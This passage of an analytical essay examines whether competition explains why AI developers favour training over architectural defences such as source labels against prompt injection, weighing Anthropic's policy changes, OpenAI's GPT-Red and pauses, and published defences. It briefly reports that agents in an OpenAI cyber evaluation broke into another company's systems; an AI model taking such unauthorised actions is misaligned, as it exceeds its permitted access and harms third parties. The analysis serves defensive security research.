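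Outside readers disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but didn't lower any of its existing protections. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that attributing the change to competitive pressure "oversimplifies the situation" but "doesn't seem wrong". He also reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4, which still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

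GovAI also notes that Anthropic promised to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective than its own and it can introduce them at a similar cost, so competition can also raise standards. If the promise covered prompt injection, Anthropic could have to adopt a source label after a rival proved its value in a frontier model.

### Signs that developers invest anyway

OpenAI used a great deal of computing power to train GPT-Red and has called work on prompt injection one of its top priorities. This suggests that competition has not led developers to neglect the problem. If competition does push architectural work aside, it would have to do so by leading developers to choose training instead.

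Developers also use resistance to injection as a selling point. Anthropic published a comparison in which its models had lower attack success rates than OpenAI's, and it advertised Opus 5.5 as more resistant than its predecessor. It presumably expects some buyers to care, so b isn't zero. But a developer gets no credit in such a comparison for guaranteeing that a particular attack can't succeed.

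Large companies also fund architectural research on the harness, such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL, Microsoft's FIDES and Meta's Rule of Two. Strong competition evidently hasn't stopped these companies from studying such defences or telling rivals about them.

Competition may have more influence over what companies ship. The Frontier Model Forum warns that restricting an agent may make it less usable and advises companies to weigh this against security. It presents this as a usability trade-off and not a competitive one, but the two are hard to separate. If one assistant can handle a user's whole inbox and another has to keep asking for help, some users will choose the first even if it is less secure.

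OpenAI accepted delays in summer 2026. After agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its infrastructure, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. It also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a new model with advanced hacking abilities.

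OpenAI paused because of the models' cyber capabilities and the risk of unauthorised actions, not because of prompt injection. The pauses show that a developer can slow down in a competitive market when the danger is serious and plainly its own responsibility, but not that OpenAI would delay a product to build an architectural defence. OpenAI was also willing to accept some loss of usefulness, since it warned that Astra's extra checks could interrupt legitimate work.

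### Other reasons for the lack of in-model work

Competition is one of several possible reasons developers don't describe source labels in their frontier networks. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were the main reason.

| Explanation | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| Competition | Developers shelve designs that work, and use them more where buyers pay for security or the law makes developers liable |
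| No method proven at frontier scale | Promising results in small models, problems in larger ones or harder tasks, and wide adoption after a convincing large test |
| Quick gains from training | Spending on training while attack success rates fall, and more interest in architecture if they stop falling |
| Agents must follow some instructions in data | Strict separation in narrow tools but not in general-purpose agents, including those from non-commercial projects |
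| Unpublished work | Patents, job advertisements or accounts from former staff, and perhaps source labels in the companies' open models |

The first explanation, that competition pushes architectural work aside, is an inference from developers' incentives. Direct evidence would have to show that a developer dropped a promising design to keep up with a rival, and neither the Atlas launch nor Anthropic's change of policy shows this. Such evidence could come from a budget, a staffing record or an interview. The inference is reasonable, but the lack of published work could have other causes.

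The best-supported explanation is that no method has been proven. ASIDE did badly with tools when Shilov and colleagues tried it on a larger model, and their own attention gates made an agent much less useful on one benchmark. A developer could reasonably wait for better results even if it had no competitors. University researchers, who have no products to sell, haven't solved these problems either, although they also lack the computing power to test a frontier model.

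Results with source labels in small models suggest that Schneier and Raghavan are too pessimistic in thinking that prompt injection may be unsolvable in today's models. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they add that an agent's memory makes the problem worse, because a summary of a conversation can preserve an injected instruction, while deleting the conversation loses everything useful in it. A developer who shared their view would have little reason to pay for research on source labels.

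OpenAI's researchers planned in 2024 to explore special embeddings, but the company's later papers are about training. OpenAI may have tried the embeddings and found they didn't help, or never tried them because training was progressing quickly. It may also have decided that changing the network would delay its next model. Only the last explanation would support the argument that competition pushes architectural work aside, and OpenAI's published work doesn't show which explanation is true.

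Training produces gains quickly. OpenAI can train a new version of its browser agent on a newly discovered attack and send that version to every Atlas user. Changing how the network represents its input requires at least retraining the model and then checking that it has kept its other abilities. Even a developer with no rivals might put most of its money into training as long as attack success rates keep falling.

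Anderson's work suggests why this approach may eventually disappoint. Suppose a large program has 1,000,000 bugs, and each would take an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10,000,000 hours finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from his own figures, but the attacker has the advantage either way.)

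One solution is a fix that removes a whole class of bugs. Anderson's example is a new compiler that might eliminate a common kind of memory error. A reliable source label would be such a fix for prompt injection. Training falls between that and repairing bugs one at a time, because a model that learns to resist one attack also tends to resist similar ones. Developers therefore have less reason to change the architecture than Anderson's arithmetic implies.

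The need to follow some instructions in data explains the lack of strict separation better than it explains the lack of labels. A network that could never act on outside text would be of little use to a programmer, whichever developer made it. But a label could still allow this, because a developer could train the model to follow labelled instructions when the user has asked for it and ignore them otherwise. The model would still need a lot of training, and the developer would have to show that it did better than the same training with ordinary role tags.

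Finally, developers may be doing this work without publishing it. OpenAI released its open model GPT-OSS-20B without attention gates, but a company might keep its best methods out of a model it gives away, because competitors could copy a defence that worked. A lack of publications could therefore mean that competition has discouraged the research, or that it has kept successful research secret.
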